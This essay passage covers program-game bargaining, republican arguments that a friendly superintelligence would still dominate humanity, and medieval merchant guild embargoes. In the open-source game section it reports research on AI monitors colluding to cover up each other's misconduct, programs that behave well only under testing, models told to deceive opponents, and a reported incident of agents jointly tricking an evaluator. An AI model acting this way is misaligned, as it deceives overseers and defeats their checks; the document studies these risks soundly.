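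In practice, people can often observe only part of what a leader does. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studied this case with security in mind, such as when an attacker can watch some guards but not others. In one example, the leader has four possible actions. The leader gets 2 if the other player cannot observe its habits at all, and 6.5 if the other player can observe them fully. If the other player can tell only which of two pairs each action belongs to, the leader can get 3.5. It can build a reputation for how often it uses each pair, but within a pair it will do whatever suits it, and the other player knows that. In the unequal game, a strong player whose sharing and seizing looked alike to the other player would get 0 again.

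### Incompatible demands

The folk theorem shows which agreements are possible but not which one the players will reach. The strong player wants both to submit the text that leads to (8, 2), while the weak player prefers the text that leads to (5, 5). If each submits its preferred text, the texts don't match and both programs carry out the punishment. The players then end up at (0, 2), even though each program has read the other's code.

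If one player could make its program final before the other wrote one, that order would decide the outcome. A strong player who went first would get (8, 2). A weak player who went first could submit a program that works only if the strong player is certain to share, and the strong player would then do best to share. Strength in this game is the ability to seize, which doesn't by itself give a player the first move.

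The same problem arises between equals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. One person gets 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the other has the opposite preferences. A third slot gives each of them 1, and failing to agree gives them nothing. Each person may expect the other's program to back down when it reads a program that always insists on one slot. If both expect this, each submits a program that insists on their own preferred slot, and they never meet.

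DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding a routine for renegotiation. Each program has a default and checks whether the two defaults would lead to a wasteful result. If they would, and both programs propose the same improvement, they play it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, they could settle on the third slot. Being willing to renegotiate need not weaken a player's bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another. One assumption is that nobody expects the other side to punish them for being willing.

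This remedy works for the meeting, but it would do little for the weak player in the unequal game. The strong player's worst efficient outcome is 5. The weak player's worst efficient outcome is 1, when it works and the strong player seizes, which is less than the 2 it can get by staying idle.

### Reading programs that are not copies

The copy-matching program is also very fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if somebody in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. Even an extra space in the text could cause this.

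One way round this is a program that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this with a computer proof checker in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

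A program can also run the other program and copy what it does. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a version that avoids an endless chain of programs running each other. It cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. If that probability is 0.1, two such programs run nine simulations on average before one cooperates immediately, and every program up the chain then copies that move. This method can handle programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. However, Cooper and colleagues show that simulation cannot reach every agreement in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

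Language models can now read and write strategies of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The strategies came from a public library, so their writers weren't trying to fool the models.

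Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model write programs to play against each other. Before each rewrite, each copy could read its opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive wrote some programs apparently meant mainly to mislead the opponent, but they exploited cooperative opponents only moderately. After the first round, the programs mostly stopped analysing each other's code and relied on the history of play, which suggests that code was not always the most useful information. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that perfect access to the opponent's code may be unrealistic outside an experiment. Newer models presumably read code better, but they can probably also write code that is harder to read.

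### Partial transparency

Most real agents are partly transparent. A customer may be able to test a company's AI model without seeing its internal workings, and an investor may read a company's bylaws without knowing how its directors will interpret them.

Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. They define transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty that this information removes, from 0 (no information about the opponent) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). They also give each program a level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if the chance that it faces a program it would cooperate with under full transparency is at least 80 percent.

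This was tested on the prisoner's dilemma with a library of eight small programs. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population also reached full cooperation at 0.48. Less cautious programs needed less information. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about how opponents behaved and 0.07 for information about the text of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under full transparency.

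The sharp threshold may not hold in other settings. With eight programs, one new equilibrium can change the overall result. Some of the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but the single threshold disappeared. They have not proved that more transparency always helps, and at a few low levels of transparency their populations cycled without settling.

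Duclaux and colleagues did prove a more general result. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. Then the non-random program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the non-random equilibria of the original game. In the unequal game, that means (0, 2). Even a great deal of information about the strong player's program does not help an observer if none of it distinguishes a program that shares from one that seizes. The paper's example is testing a program on a set of inputs. If the program can distinguish the tests from real use, it can behave well in every test and differently afterwards. The general result deserves more weight than the threshold, because it does not depend on the choice of eight programs.

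### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation between the two players benefits them but may harm other people. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that developers use to check one another's work. Each system might gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would prefer that neither reported anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means covering up misconduct. The people who rely on the reports are the weaker party, and they are less safe when the systems can read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other.

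Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. They treat this as a puzzle about why AI agents cooperate, and do not claim that the agents' knowledge of each other caused the cooperation.

Businesses were making visible conditional promises long before this. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work from 1986 on sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Suppose two shops buy an item for 6 and sell it for 10, the price a monopolist would charge, and each makes a profit of 200 from its 50 customers. Without the promise, a shop that cut its price to 9 could attract all 100 customers and make 300. With the promise, the other shop's price also falls to 9, so each keeps its 50 customers and makes only 150. Neither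 shop has a reason to cut its price, so customers keep paying 10, even though the guarantee appears to benefit them.

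## A master known to be kind

Bargaining experiments and program games measure a weaker party's position by what it ends up with. By that measure, someone under a powerful but generous person is doing well. Political philosophers who call themselves republicans, after ancient Rome rather than the American party, think this measure misses what is worst about such a life. Philip Pettit, the Princeton philosopher who has done most to revive the tradition, told Persuasion that the Romans illustrated the problem with the image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle.

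Suppose the slave also knows that his master is kind, having watched him for thirty years and never seen him forbid anything. Few weaker parties know this much about a dominant party's intentions. Republicans say the slave is still unfree, and that learning more about his master could not change this. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who thought a man was a slave even if he served "the best and gentlest man in the world."

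### Living by permission

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit held that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary, in this definition, if nothing forces the interfering party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled," which makes it clearer that the question is who has the final say, not whether the decision is good. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he counts it as interference to remove an option, attach a penalty to it, deceive someone about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things.

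The master fits this definition without doing anything, because he could sell the slave or lock him up tomorrow and wouldn't have to ask anyone. Pettit compares the slave to a worker whose employer could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The worker can speak only because the employer permits it. Likewise, the slave can go to market when he wants to only because the master doesn't mind. Pettit concludes that the slave is subject to the master's will even when the two want the same thing. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), which goes on to attack this view, quotes Pettit as saying that freedom requires independence from the will of others, "even the goodwill of others."

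Pettit also argues that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave with a harsh master could become free by charming him. Pettit finds this absurd, because nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet." A slave who charms his master has a better life, but he still depends on his master's permission and has to keep charming him. The argument is weaker when the master's kindness is certain, because the slave then has no need to flatter him.

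In that case Pettit has to rely on standing. His rough test of freedom, the eyeball test, is whether people can look each other in the eye without having reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer to it. The test depends on having reason to fear rather than feeling fear, since a slave may be brave and a citizen timid. In Pettit's view, people who learn only afterwards that somebody had this power over them were unfree at the time, so visibility neither creates nor removes domination.

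A critic might ask why the slave of a perfectly reliable master should be afraid. The 2026 paper answers by separating two grounds for concern. One is the probability of interference, which concerns the weaker party's safety and falls as the master proves reliable. The other is the master's power to interfere, which concerns the weaker party's status and stays the same however unlikely he is to use it.

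### Law, divided power and contestation

Pettit thinks power is compatible with freedom when the people subject to it control how its holder uses it. His example is a woman who hands a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When he refuses to give it back at once, he frustrates her, but on terms she set. If he had taken the key for her own good without asking, he would have dominated her.

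Pettit relies mainly on law to protect private citizens from one another. The law defines basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and entering contracts, and protects them equally for everyone. He compares laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being there. Protection need not be total, and social norms can sometimes provide it. Pettit also wants the state to support people who cannot support themselves, partly because desperate people sign contracts that put them at someone else's mercy, and support would give them a better alternative.

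A state strong enough to restrain every private master could become the worst master of all. Pettit argued in 1997 that citizens must therefore be able to contest a decision effectively when it ignores their interests or ideas. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit describe two levels of popular control. At the first, people campaign, vote and go to court. At the second, the government knows that people are ready to resist if it breaks the democratic rules.

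James Madison gave the classic argument for dividing power in *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution. Because he did not expect officials to restrain themselves out of virtue, he argued that the constitution should give each branch the means to resist the others and tie officials' ambitions to the powers of their office, so that they would want to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. The constitution would also divide power between the states and the federal government. Madison still regarded dependence on the people as the primary control on government.

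Madison also wrote that if angels governed, nobody would need controls on government. His argument for controls is about safety. On Pettit's definition, a government of angels that nobody could challenge or remove would dominate its subjects however well it ruled. The two men would build much the same institutions, but only Pettit's reason for them would still hold if the rulers were certain to be good.

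### The objection from probability

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter in effect agree with Madison about the angels. They think of freedom as the absence of prevention, and they reply to Pettit that the probability of interference is what matters. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, which defends the republican side, summarises their view as saying that people are unfree in proportion to the likelihood of actual interference. Simpson describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower anybody but lives in seclusion, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates people without making them any less free.

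Goldwater reports that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their account, the slave's unfreedom depends on contingent facts about the master. They can still explain why nearly all slaves have been very unfree, because most masters were not reliably kind and a master has power over almost everything a slave does. Even having to flatter the master reduces a slave's freedom, since a slave who may visit his family only after an hour of compliments is not free to visit them without the compliments. Carter has argued that the two conceptions would in practice lead to the same judgments about how free people are.

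The probability view and Pettit's view disagree when the master is both kind and predictable. If a master has a 1 percent chance of stopping his slave from travelling in any given year, and robbers have a 2 percent chance of stopping a citizen, then the slave is freer to travel on the probability view. Pettit can accept that the slave is safer on the road, but he would point out that the citizen can report the robbers, while the slave has nobody to report his master to. Lovett and Pettit likewise accept that a kind master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, but insist that both suffer domination in the same sense.

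Kramer and Carter are right about safety. If the master is certain to stay kind, a law that stops him from being cruel will not spare the slave any harm. But that is hard to be certain of, even if the master's character never changes. A slave who has never defied his master knows how the master treats obedient slaves, and thirty more years of obedience will not show him how the master treats defiant ones. Pettit mentions Torvald and Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, as a case of a husband with legal power over his wife. Torvald dotes on Nora for years. When he learns that she once forged a signature to borrow money for a journey that saved his life, he declares her unfit to bring up their children, and he forgives her only when the threat to his reputation has passed.

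Pettit himself uses Torvald and Nora to answer a different critic, Niko Kolodny, who argues in a 2023 book that people really object to the inferiority in slavery. On Kolodny's account, which Pettit calls subordination, superior power makes someone an inferior only if it registers in the relationship, for example because the stronger party uses or welcomes it or because the weaker party submits. Pettit replies that, if so, an entirely well-meaning Torvald who regretted his legal power could solve Nora's problem without any change in the law. Nora could also solve it by being defiant, and would be partly to blame if she weren't. That seems an unwelcome result, although Kolodny calls for legal protections in marriage and employment. Both philosophers care about status, but they disagree about whether power alone is enough to lower it.

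### Who restrains the people?

Simpson argues from Pettit's own premises that nobody can have the kind of freedom Pettit describes. If only an external check on the powerful can make other people free, the state has to restrain private masters and the people have to restrain the state. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so citizens have to be able to combine. But people who can combine against a government can also combine against any individual citizen. Everyone is therefore at the mercy of the other citizens if they can combine, or of the state if they can't.

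Simpson's main example has three masters and one slave. No master can interfere alone, but any two can do it together. In one version, the first master wants to interfere and the other two are kind and refuse. The slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because the only change is in one master's intentions, and Pettit doesn't allow good intentions to count. The slave would still be wise to stay on good terms with all three.

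Simpson then describes a Dalit, a member of the castes once called Untouchables, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not a group. If every villager now rejects caste, Simpson says, only their convictions protect him, and they could give those up as easily as a kind master could give up his kindness. Yet calling the man unfree seems odd. Simpson would drop Pettit's requirement of an external check and accept that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

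Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine do not yet have the power to do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, and two people living nearby who would each like to attack her but could succeed only together. An attack requires that both want it, that this is common knowledge between them, and that they share an idea of where and when to meet. Two strangers will normally lack the common knowledge and the plan, and either would take a serious risk by sounding out the other. Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if its members would have the common knowledge and the plan as soon as they wanted to act, and say that a group without this capacity dominates nobody. Three kind masters therefore do dominate their slave if all they lack is a shared wish to interfere.

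On this account, citizens may be able to unite effectively against their government without being able to do so against each other. If a government suspends elections, protesters can expect support from strangers, and civic groups know how to organise protests. Someone who proposed attacking a random neighbour would get no such support, and the same people would probably oppose him. Madison had already suggested in *Federalist 51* that a majority is unlikely to unite for an unjust purpose in a large society with many different interests.

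This is a good reply for random neighbours, but mobs seldom choose their victims at random. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a Black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one person orders the customer out, the others will help. They can act together without planning because they share the same prejudice. Lovett and Pettit rightly say that government can make such circumstances rarer, but the case shows that the protection is weakest for people who already face a shared prejudice.

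Their reply also weakens Pettit's argument from flattery. They admit that masters who are not yet a capable team might become one so easily that the slave already has good reason to defer to them. They call this fear of a power that might form, not domination, but the slave still has to flatter the masters. If people can have reason to flatter without anyone dominating them, flattery is poorer evidence of domination than Pettit's earlier argument suggested.

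### When private knowledge of kindness is not enough

Ingham and Lovett make the reply more precise with a game. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 5 from keeping a third person off the street. Each loses 2 by joining the attempt, which succeeds only if both join. Each therefore ends up with 3 if both join, a neighbour who joins alone loses 2, and both get 0 if neither joins. They act if each expects the other to join, but if each is sure the other will stay at home, neither acts, however much they want to be rid of the third person. Ingham and Lovett hold that in the second case the pair has no real ability to interfere, and that most collections of strangers are in that position.

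The result depends on each neighbour being sure what the other will do. With these numbers, a neighbour does better by joining if he thinks the chance that the other will join is above 40 percent. If success were worth 20 to him instead of 5, a chance above 10 percent would be enough, so intense hatred can make up for much doubt. Ingham and Lovett also consider the case where one villager attacks with little hope of support and others follow. They think it is usually safe to ignore anyone so reckless, which is true in peaceful places but less true where people have seen such attacks succeed.

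They also explain which dangers a free person may ignore. Someone's flatmate could in principle be willing to go to prison to keep her indoors. If it became common knowledge that he wasn't, nobody would act differently, because nobody was planning around the possibility. Ingham and Lovett call such possible preferences ignorable. Having a power over someone is not domination if the law deters its use so strongly that only people with ignorable preferences would use it. But a slave's master may only have to get out of his chair and give the foreman an order. If it became common knowledge that he would never do so, the slave would stop trying to please him, so the possibility isn't ignorable.

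This test shows a weakness of private knowledge. Ingham and Lovett describe a wife who is confident that her husband will never use his legal power to stop her from working. Employers don't know this, so they make less effort to recruit her. She expects this, so she has less reason to learn a trade. Even if employers did know, she might not know that they did. Her husband's unused power still keeps her from having a career, even though his goodwill is real and she can see it.

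Taken literally, the test also implies that a slave is free if his master's kindness is already common knowledge, because nothing changes when people learn of it again and the master's cruelty therefore becomes ignorable. Pettit could not accept this. Ingham and Lovett could answer that nobody's future intentions are ever so widely known. That is plausible, but their objection to the kind master would then be that his goodwill is too uncertain or too private, which is close to what Kramer and Carter say.

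It also remains unclear how much protection is enough. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds the republican requirement too vague to settle whether republican freedom is possible. Much of the disagreement between Simpson and his critics over who counts as free concerns safety, such as how easily people combine and what stops them. Evidence about mobs and protests could settle part of that disagreement. Pettit's dispute with Kramer and Carter, by contrast, is about status. They could agree on the probability of every possible harm and still disagree about whether the kind master's slave is free.

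### A machine as the master

Some philosophers have applied the example to AI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine that once computers got control, humans would survive at their sufferance, and that with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this prospect have tried to work out how to make a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in almost every field, friendly to humanity. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not be enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

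1. A party dominates others if it is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it wants to.
2. Power over others is arbitrary unless they can contest its use and, in the last resort, take it away.
3. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in human choices and to defeat human attempts to limit its power.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wants but not what it is able to do.
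5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate humanity and make people unfree.
6. Freedom matters enough to give people a strong reason not to create such a machine.

Sparrow takes the third premise from writers on superintelligence and says he cannot judge how likely a superintelligence is. He considers the suggestion that it might consult people and carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. He replies that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, but that people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

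Sparrow also discusses a machine that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He thinks people would still be subject to its whims if it could harm them should it ever want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to. This distinction follows from Pettit's view, which Simpson reports, that an internal obstacle can count as a check if it disables someone as a phobia does. Such a design would limit the machine's power, whereas ordinary friendliness would not. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this limit into a superintelligence. He adds that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong.

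Much of the argument rests on status, but someone can care about status and still reject the argument. Sparrow thinks that people and a superintelligence could never pass the eyeball test, because they would not be equals. But on Kolodny's account, only individual, natural persons can make someone an inferior. A machine could put people in danger, but it could not rank above them any more than a flood could, although the people who owned or directed the machine could still make others their inferiors.

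Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity and asks whether this would be so bad. He compares it with God, whom he takes to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as such a machine. His argument can be set out in the same way:

1. People could not contest or remove God's power any more than a superintelligence's, so if Sparrow's argument is sound, they should not want God to exist either.
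2. Anyone who does want God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.
3. The one to reject is that people should want to be completely free, because it is sometimes better for someone to have the power to stop them from doing wrong.
4. They should want to be "optimally free," meaning as free as possible alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so.
5. If a friendly superintelligence were such a power, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

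The comparison with God will persuade only people who want God to exist. Others can accept Sparrow's conclusion about both. Luck's third step matters more, and he supports it with a story about the far future. Humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy or subdue every alien civilization that might threaten it. In one version, humanity's superintelligence cannot act against human interests and the plan goes ahead, while in the other it can, and it stops the plan. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the superintelligence dominates humanity.

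He is surely right about that, but in the story humanity is the dominant party, and the machine protects the aliens by restraining humanity, as the law protects a slave by restraining his master. A republican can welcome that and still object that nobody restrains the machine. The machine also doesn't need unlimited power to save the aliens. It could do so just as well if it had the power to stop the attack but people could overrule it on other matters.

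Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. Luck grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, and courts can take them away from abusive parents, but people under a superintelligence might have neither safeguard. Gheaus wants parents to raise children with as little domination as they can.

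Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become a machine's pets. Luck doesn't claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he isn't confident that it would interfere only for the right reasons, though his argument depends on a machine that does. He borrows his conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who derives God's goodness from God's knowledge and perfect freedom. Nobody could establish a machine's goodness that way, so people would have to examine and test the machine. They would have to do this before it had overwhelming power, because afterwards they could not act on what they learned.

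## Medieval merchants and the rulers who could rob them

A foreign merchant in medieval Europe had the most bargaining power before he left home. He could stay there or take his cloth somewhere else, so a ruler who wanted to collect tolls from him had good reason to promise him protection. Once the merchant had unloaded, the ruler could seize the cloth, or save money on guards and let the townspeople seize it. The ruler may have meant the promise when he made it, but keeping it now cost him money.

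Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, describes the risks merchants faced. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an Englishman of not repaying a loan. English traders broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put the lender and five others in the stocks, and robbed the rest. In 1283 Edward I noted that England protected foreigners' property so badly that "many merchants are put off from coming to this land."

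Merchants came when they trusted a ruler's protection. In 1161 Genoa and the North African ruler Abd al-Mumin signed a fifteen-year agreement that secured Genoese property and cut customs duties only slightly. Genoese trade there had never exceeded 500 lire a year before the agreement, but it rose to 1,057 lire afterward. Greif thinks the agreement held because the two sides were political allies. Merchants needed some other reason to trust rulers who were not their allies.

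### What a city gains by cheating

In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), Greif, Milgrom and Weingast used a model of repeated trade to study when a ruler who cares only about revenue would keep such a promise. The model treats the ruler and the town as one player, the city, whose aims the merchants know exactly. The merchants are safe only if the city would lose more by cheating them than it would gain.

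In each period, *x* merchants bring goods to the city, and their trade has a total value of *f*(*x*). This value is highest at *x*\*, the efficient volume of trade, beyond which the market is overcrowded. The city takes a share τ of the value as a toll and spends a share *c* on protection, so an honest city earns (τ − *c*)*f*(*x*). If it leaves a fraction ε of the merchants unprotected, it saves ε*cf*(*x*). Those merchants still pay the toll and their own expenses, but they earn nothing.

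The city faces the same choice every period and values next period's income at a fraction δ of income now. An income of 1 in every future period is therefore worth γ = δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today.

Suppose *f*(*x*) = *x*(200 − *x*), the toll is 0.10, protection costs 0.06, δ is 0.8 and a period is a year. Trade peaks at 10,000, with 100 merchants. The city collects 1,000 in tolls, spends 600 on protection and keeps 400. Since γ is 4, its future income is worth 1,600 today. If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 6. Its future loss depends on how many merchants stay away afterwards.

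| Merchants who stay away | City's yearly income afterwards | Future loss, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399.96 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 399 | 4 |
| 7 | 398.04 | 7.84 |
| 10 | 396 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,600 |

### When only the victims and their friends stay away

If only the victim stays away, the city gives up 0.16 to save 6. Ninety-nine merchants do almost as much business as a hundred, because at the peak one more merchant adds almost nothing to the total. The city would do best to cheat 19 merchants at once, which saves 114 and costs about 58. If four friends of a single victim also leave, the future loss is 4, which is still less than the 6 the city saves by cheating.

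Greif and colleagues proved that no equilibrium has the city treating every merchant honestly at the efficient volume of trade, whatever the toll, the cost of protection or the city's patience. Cheating a small share of the merchants is profitable whenever *cf*(*x*) is greater than γ(τ − *c*)*xf*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the value that one more merchant adds. At the efficient volume *f*′(*x*) is zero, which makes the right-hand side zero while the left-hand side stays positive. Folk theorems for repeated games usually show that patient players can cooperate, but patience doesn't help here because the city loses almost nothing each year by cheating a few merchants.

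Gossip doesn't help either if the number of merchants who hear about an abuse is at most a fixed multiple *K* of the number cheated. The loss on the right-hand side is then multiplied by at most *K*, so it is still zero.

The table seems to contradict this result, since ten leavers cost the city 16, and even seven are enough to deter it. The difference comes from the size of the merchants. In the example, cheating a share ε of the merchants saves 600ε. If ten leave for each one cheated, the future loss is 160,000ε², which is less than the saving if ε is below 0.375 percent. A city with 100 merchants cannot stay below that limit, because a single merchant is 1 percent of the total. But Greif and colleagues treat merchants as points on a line, so their city can cheat as small a share as it likes. If 10,000 small merchants carried the same trade, the city could profitably cheat up to 37 of them,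 even if ten left for each one cheated. The theorem therefore fits a busy port with many small traders better than one with a few large ones.

### An announcement that everyone hears

If all 100 merchants stay away, the city loses 1,600 to save 6. In the next version of the model, a merchant guild, an association of traders from the same town or region, looks out for abuses and announces an embargo when it finds one. Merchants come to the city until they hear such an announcement, and then stop. The city protects them until then, and cheats anyone who comes during an embargo. As long as the toll leaves merchants able to cover their own expenses, these strategies form an equilibrium at the efficient volume if

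*c* ≤ γ(τ − *c*).

The city now compares what it saves by cheating an average merchant with what it would earn from an average merchant in future, so it no longer matters that the last merchant is worth almost nothing to it. In the example, the condition is 0.06 ≤ 0.16. The guild doesn't have to be well informed. If it has only a 1 percent chance of noticing that the city cheated one merchant, the city saves 6 but can expect to lose 16. A city that cheated everyone would save 600 and lose 1,600.

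At this stage the guild makes an abuse common knowledge. It cannot punish anybody, and it tells merchants nothing new about the city's character. A merchant who hears in a tavern about a robbery may think that few others know of it. He can then expect trade to go on as before, so he has little reason to give up a profitable trip. After a public announcement, he expects the others to stay away and knows that they expect the same of him. The city's rulers also expect merchants to stay away, so they are less likely to cheat anyone.

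Merchants also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. Medieval trading privileges were often ambiguous and news travelled slowly, so honest people could disagree about whether a ruler had broken his word. In 1261 merchants from five towns agreed to boycott anyone in England who cheated one of them over wool and refused to make amends. Each town was to have one man to judge complaints.

### Merchants who break the embargo

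In this equilibrium, the city robs the few merchants who still come during an embargo, because it expects the embargo to continue whatever it does, so honesty would bring it no future trade. Greif and colleagues find this implausible. A city short of trade would surely welcome a merchant who broke the embargo, and might be able to make him a credible promise. When few merchants come, each one's future trade is worth more to the city, so his own threat to leave may be enough to protect him.

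In the example, the city could deal honestly with about 76 merchants on this basis, and each would be tempted by trade worth 124 instead of 100. The city would earn 377 a year instead of 400, so the embargo would cost it only about 92 in today's terms. That loss would still deter it from cheating one merchant if the guild were sure to notice. But the city could cheat 24 merchants, save 144 and keep trading with the other 76.

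Greif and colleagues conclude that guilds needed power over their own members as well as a way to reach them. Merchants could restrain a ruler only because they had given up some of their own freedom to trade. Many guilds had that power over members because they controlled valuable privileges at home, such as the exclusive right to retail in the town or an exemption from tolls. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban lost the right to sell, lodge or eat with the others. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, German towns stopped exporting grain to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch their own smugglers. The Norwegians ran so short of food that they had to make amends.

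### Tabriz and Bruges

In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, on the trade route to the Persian Gulf and the Far East, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders. Genoa declared an embargo and enforced it. Three years later, the Genoese merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest way home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to justify the route to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because he had carried no merchandise.

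In 1344 the ruler sent ambassadors to promise compensation and better treatment. Genoa lifted the embargo and its merchants hurried back, but robberies and killings cost them 200,000 lire. A later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians to return but could not give the guarantees they wanted, and they did not trust a promise alone.

Genoa was as well organised as the model requires, and its embargo extracted a promise from the ruler. But the threat of another embargo didn't make him keep it. A ruler who cared little about the future would behave this way, and so would one who could not control his own subjects.

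German merchants embargoed Bruges more than once, so their embargoes can be compared. They won trading privileges there in 1252 and set up a *Kontor*, an office that any German merchant in the city could join. After repeated abuses, they moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg in 1280, along with most other foreign merchants. They returned two years later, when Bruges agreed to new terms. According to Greif, Bruges then kept its word to the other foreigners but not to the Germans. He argues that the city had noticed that the Kontor could not stop Germans outside Bruges from coming to trade during an embargo.

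The German towns later gained more control over their merchants. When Bremen refused to join the embargo on Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreign merchants, and Bruges respected the resulting agreement for decades.

A third dispute began around 1350, over losses that German merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the towns, by now known as the Hansa, held their first general assembly and put the Kontor under its authority. They declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to tempt Cologne, a Hansa town, with special privileges, but Cologne refused. In 1360 Bruges gave in, and the merchants had their privileges written out in enough detail to prevent one-sided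 interpretations.

This sequence fits the theory well, but it includes only three embargoes, and other things changed between them. The success of 1307 came 23 years after Bremen's expulsion, so it is hard to be sure that the expulsion led to it.

### Did compensation make expulsion unnecessary?

von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, doubt that the threat of expulsion kept merchants in line. Bremen traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years and applied to return only in 1358. When the Prussian towns refused to join an embargo against Flanders in 1388, the Hansa deliberately did not expel them. Von der Fehr and Harbord know of no other town that the Hansa expelled for refusing to join an embargo.

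They argue that guilds could do without expulsion because they demanded compensation. In their model, the guild ends an embargo as soon as the city pays the victims enough to cancel its gain from cheating. In the earlier example, a payment of 7.5 one year later is worth 6 today, exactly what the city saved by cheating one merchant.

Suppose the city has cheated one merchant and 76 embargo-breakers now offer to trade. If it deals honestly with them from then on, its income is worth about 1,885 today. If it robs them, pays the guild 7.5 the next year and returns to full trade, its income is worth about 2,536. Merchants can work this out, so they stay at home because they expect to be robbed if they break the embargo. Most of them receive no compensation for staying at home, and they need none because they are avoiding a loss. The argument assumes that the guild will not retaliate on behalf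 of embargo-breakers.

Bruges's payments to German merchants included 4,111 Flemish pounds in 1360, 11,100 in 1392 for confiscated goods and 8,000 in 1438 for the murder of Germans at Sluis, according to von der Fehr and Harbord.

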